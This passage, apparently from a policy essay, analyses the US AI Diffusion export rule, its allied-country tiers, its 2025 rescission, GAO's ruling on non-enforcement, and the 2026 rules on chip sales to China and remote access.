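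Medill on the Hill reports that at the November 2025 House hearing on chipmaking tools, Wolf linked BIS's staff shortages to federal layoffs and restructuring. He urged members to find ways for the bureau to hire more technical specialists, Mandarin speakers and people with intelligence experience. Citizen Portal's *Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity* (2025), an AI-written summary, quotes him as saying that the government should control an item if national security warrants it, and otherwise not. Neither account includes any comment from him on the AI Diffusion rule.

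### The 18 countries and the rest

Wolf has not publicly applied these tests to the rule, so the comparison here is not his. The rule was a unilateral control with exemptions for friendly countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose the 18 AIA countries by two criteria: the government had taken measures against diversion, and the country had an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to serve common security interests. In explaining the control on model weights, BIS instead described the second criterion in terms of economic benefits. Neither version required a country to adopt matching controls on chips or weights. One of Wolf's 2024 suggestions was to keep requiring licences even for allies until they adopted the same controls. Under the AI Diffusion rule, the 18 countries already had their exemption and gained nothing more by changing their laws.

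The list left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members and 19 of the United States' NATO allies. Poland, Portugal, Greece, the Czech Republic and the three Baltic states were in the middle group, as were Israel, Singapore, the Philippines and India, whose basic allocation was no larger than Malta's.

The exclusion of Poland and the Baltic states is especially odd by Wolf's standards. In 2023 he praised the 38-country coalition that had imposed controls on Russia, calling it effectively a fifth export control regime. All 18 AIA countries belonged to it, but so did about 20 countries that BIS left off the list, including Poland and the Baltic states. BIS did not say which criterion those four had failed. If it was the second, they faced caps because of the state of their AI industries, which has little to do with whether chips would leak to China.

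The division also cut across the EU's single market. A company in Munich could buy any number of chips for use there, but it needed another authorisation to move them to its data centre near Warsaw. Under the new administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security complained in May 2025 that the rule would have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Wolf's warning about uncertainty also applies to these countries, because a government that knew its allocation only until 2027 had a reason to look for other suppliers, even if none could yet match Nvidia.

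Buyers in the 18 countries also had to promise not to pass chips to companies outside the group and certify that they would respect US restrictions on end uses and end users, including the Entity List. A Dutch buyer therefore had to accept restrictions that Wolf said no other government had adopted. BIS already claimed that these restrictions applied to US-controlled chips everywhere, so the certificate mostly put an existing demand in writing. The headquarters test could have caused more trouble. If a company headquartered in Singapore bought a Dutch data centre operator, the operator would lose the exception, even if its staff, its building and the Dutch laws it operated under stayed the same.

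### The case for the rule

Sullivan argued that the rule would make it hard for rivals to get around US controls by smuggling chips or renting them remotely, and would encourage partner countries to use vendors that met American security standards. Raimondo said it would protect the most advanced technology while spreading the benefits widely. BIS also reasoned that keeping the newest models and largest clusters in a few places at first would give the government time to study the risks of each generation before it spread. Meanwhile, people elsewhere could use the models over the internet.

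A worldwide licence requirement makes it much harder for smugglers to buy chips through a company in a third country. The rule also steered computing power towards allies without waiting for them to pass new laws, which matters if Wolf is right that their legal powers are so limited. The American lead in AI chips fits his exception for technologies in which the United States has a unique advantage, at least in the short term.

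However, the rule would have needed a capable BIS. An official told reporters in January 2025 that the bureau had enough resources to enforce it, though it could use more. Wolf had told Congress in 2023 that the licensing system was "already beyond full capacity", with well over 40,000 applications and other requests a year. He also said BIS lacked the resources to evaluate properly whether any of its controls worked, though in 2024 he said "most" rather than "any". If he was right, BIS could hardly carry out the ongoing evaluation of US competitiveness that ECRA requires.

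One part of Sullivan's defence was also likely to confirm what Wolf's foreign audiences suspected. Sullivan said the rule would stop AI infrastructure from moving offshore as chips and batteries had, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars to bring those industries back. A German official could accept security reasons for keeping chips away from China and still wonder why an approved American operator had to keep half its computing power in the United States, when BIS had put Germany on the low-risk list. BIS said that sending advanced AI to any foreign country, even an ally with strong export controls, adds some risk of theft. That risk could justify keeping some share at home, but BIS gave no reason for choosing half when it explained the limit.

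## The May 2025 rescission and the controls that followed

On 7 May 2025, eight days before exporters had to start complying with the AI Diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it planned to rescind and replace it. American operators therefore never had to keep half their computing power in the United States. A Commerce Department spokesperson called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Mintz's *Trump Repeals Biden AI Chip Controls and FTC Scrutinizes AI Claims* (2025).

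BIS followed on 13 May with a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and hurt relations with the countries it reduced to "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and later to issue a replacement rule, but gave no date for either.

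President Trump was visiting the United Arab Emirates at about the same time. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the United States and the Emirates announced a partnership to build a five-gigawatt AI campus there, reportedly with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Under the AI Diffusion rule, the Emirates' basic allocation would have been about 50,000 H100s through 2027, although approved operators could have installed more.

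### The guidance of 13 May

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement, all about China. Akin summarised them the same day in an unsigned alert that includes no comment from Wolf.

One document dealt with training AI models for companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Anyone selling chips for this purpose may need a licence if they know that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same applies to anyone who passes on chips that are already abroad, and to Americans who provide services for the training. "Knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability of such use, so a company could not protect itself by avoiding questions. Morrison Foerster advised companies to treat any training for a Chinese customer as a warning sign to resolve before going ahead. Akin noted that BIS could also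 put a foreign company on the Entity List for such work even if it had broken no rule.

A second document listed signs that a buyer might be diverting chips, such as never having bought advanced chips before October 2022, when the China controls began. It also recommended checks such as finding out who ultimately owned a customer.

In the third document, BIS said that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips had probably been made in violation of US controls. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars anyone from dealing in an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. BIS's announcement made it hard for companies anywhere to claim ignorance. BIS made an exception for people who obtained a chip only to test what it could do.

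### Why the rule stayed in the regulations

An announced rescission takes legal effect only when BIS amends the EAR by publishing a rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Until then, the existing text remains in force. Officials say they will not punish violations, but a company that ships without a required licence still commits one, and a later administration could decide to punish it.

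The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later pointed out that the web version of the press release said the department had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process.

In Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is 'Incredibly Unclear,' Industry Officials Say*, Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce official, said in June 2025 that she would advise clients "to comply with the rules as they are published" rather than rely on a statement on a website. She pointed out that senior officials wanted tougher penalties and had considered extending the time limit for bringing cases.

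Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association (not to be confused with Kevin Wolf) also said at the meeting that some companies had been told they could still use the rule's new licence exceptions, while others did not know whether the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 still applied. He said the association's members were also struggling with the warning about Huawei chips. It covered any action "with respect to" the chips, so even a company moving ordinary goods might not know whether one of its suppliers or carriers used one.

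It was reasonable to doubt whether the older controls still applied. Morrison Foerster took the announcement to mean that they did, which was surely what BIS intended. But BIS had replaced the narrower requirement for the most powerful chips with a worldwide one, so ignoring the new text did not restore the old one. This mattered for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS had clearly covered those subsidiaries in October 2023. It issued guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries on 31 May 2026, and its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion rule had probably contributed to the uncertainty.

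No older control on model weights existed to replace the rule's. Morrison Foerster noted that BIS had not said whether it would abandon the control on weights or bring it back in another form. The entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, stayed on the control list, and its text still required a licence.

### The ruling from Congress's auditor

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress a fast procedure for rejecting them. GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

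GAO accepted that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, so Congress had nothing to review. But it held that the decision not to enforce was a rule, because it applied to every exporter and suspended the licensing and reporting duties in the Diffusion rule. Commerce argued that it had merely told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion, and cited earlier decisions in which GAO had excused changes in how the Justice and Homeland Security departments enforced immigration law.

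GAO replied that those changes had not altered the underlying legal rights and obligations. It also discussed a programme that gave student borrowers a year's relief from the penalties for missed payments, during which the payments remained due and interest accrued. Commerce, by contrast, was treating the whole AI Diffusion rule as if it no longer existed. The department had also weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with calling it an internal matter.

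GAO's reasoning is persuasive, but the decision gave exporters little practical help. The law firm Pillsbury noted that BIS had not sent the press release to Congress or said whether it would. The firm advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. It also mentioned possible complications under General Prohibition 10. A company that resold or serviced a chip could in theory break the law if someone had earlier shipped that chip without a licence the rule's text required.

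BIS was still using some of the rule's text in April 2026, when an amendment postponing a date in its chip due-diligence rules cited the paragraph that contained the worldwide licence requirement (Federal Register, 2026).

The bureau could have avoided much of this with a short notice. In November 2025 it published a one-year stay of another rule, which extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. It prolonged the stay a year later in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), where it noted that ECRA allows such changes without prior notice or comment. With a similar stay in May 2025, exporters would have known which text applied while BIS worked on a replacement.

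### The draft that BIS withdrew

On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office for review, then withdrew it on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). In its published agenda, the government had said that BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion rule and create a more streamlined framework.

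On the same day, the government withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The two reports almost certainly describe the same document. If so, the Trump administration was considering its own worldwide requirement ten months after rejecting the Biden administration's rule. An official said the draft was preliminary.

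### Chip sales to China

By then BIS had loosened one of the controls that the AI Diffusion rule had left unchanged. On 15 January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for applications to sell certain advanced chips to China and Macau with case-by-case review.

The chip had to be on sale in the United States already. According to the text in the Federal Register (2026), the exporter also had to certify that:

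- there was enough supply of the chip in the United States;
- making chips for China would not take factory capacity away from American customers;
- the buyer had adequate security procedures;
- an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chip's performance.

At the same time, the government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Because the chips had to be tested in the United States, those made in Taiwan would presumably enter the country, where the tariff could apply to them.

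The first two conditions protect American customers' supply of chips and have little to do with how a Chinese buyer might use them. Wolf's team at Commerce had tried to keep aims like protecting domestic supply out of its decisions.

After the change, the regulations still required a licence for a Polish buyer's large order and subjected it to a national cap, which was odd given that a Chinese buyer could now hope for approval. BIS was not enforcing the restriction on Poland, however.

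### Renting chips from abroad

Wolf describes export controls as rules about three verbs, which helps to explain a gap that remained. When a company in Shanghai rents time on a chip in Malaysia, the chip doesn't move or change owners, so it is hard to say that anyone has exported, reexported or transferred it. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

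Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, drew particular attention to the gap. It supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict chip sales to the company.

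Days later BIS released an interim final rule on remote access. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Other departments routinely review BIS's rules, but here BIS publicly credited other parts of the government with writing one.

The rule still works by controlling exports, reexports and transfers within a country. It requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the sender knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), or about 758 H100s. An operator that already has its chips may also need a licence,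 because BIS treats a change of use as a transfer within the country.

The threshold is far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion rule's cutoff for model weights. But the threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres. A Chinese company could therefore try to rent smaller numbers of chips from many unconnected operators, although training one large model that way would be difficult.

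Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's statements about the legality of past arrangements "contestable". The criticism is fair, because operators had good reason to rely on the 2009 and 2014 opinions. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought BIS needed clearer powers.

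#### Five countries instead of the whole world

The same rule replaced the worldwide chip licence requirement with a narrower one. It restored the earlier requirements for three groups of countries of concern and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a higher risk of diversion. A buyer in Warsaw or Lisbon no longer needs a licence because of its location alone.

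Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new requirement in the five countries, provided the seller reports the shipments. A French operator building a data centre in Malaysia therefore needs a licence for its chips, while an American competitor does not. Under the AI Diffusion rule, both could have applied to be universal validated end users, with the same 7% limit on what they placed in Malaysia. The exemption makes some sense if BIS can supervise American companies more easily. But it also gives allied governments a new reason to suspect that Washington is helping its own industry. Wolf said in 2024 that many of his foreign audiences already suspected this.

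BIS again put the rule into effect before considering public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

### The end of the model weight control

BIS carried out the rescission in the November rule, eighteen months after announcing it. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors, reports that the rule removed the country allocations, the AIA and Low Processing Performance exceptions, and the system for validated data centres. It also removed ECCN 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights, as well as the warning to cloud providers and the definition of "model weights".

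Gayed says BIS rescinded the entire AI Diffusion rule, but Morrison Foerster identifies two parts that survived: the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception for the supply chain and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. BIS needs the worldwide reach for the control on remote access, because most of the chips are made abroad and BIS could not otherwise require a licence to ship them from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in a third country.

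ECCN 4E091 had been in the regulations for 22 months, and BIS had never enforced it. An American developer can now send the weights of a closed model to most foreign companies without a licence, however much computing power it used to train the model. The developer may still need a licence for a particular recipient or purpose, as with any unlisted technology.

In June 2026, while the unenforced control, ECCN 4E091, was still in the regulations, the government also placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Those controls have since ended. ECCN 4E091 would have applied to any developer whose closed model passed a published threshold. A company could therefore have estimated before training whether it would need a licence, but it cannot plan this way for a control that names its model.
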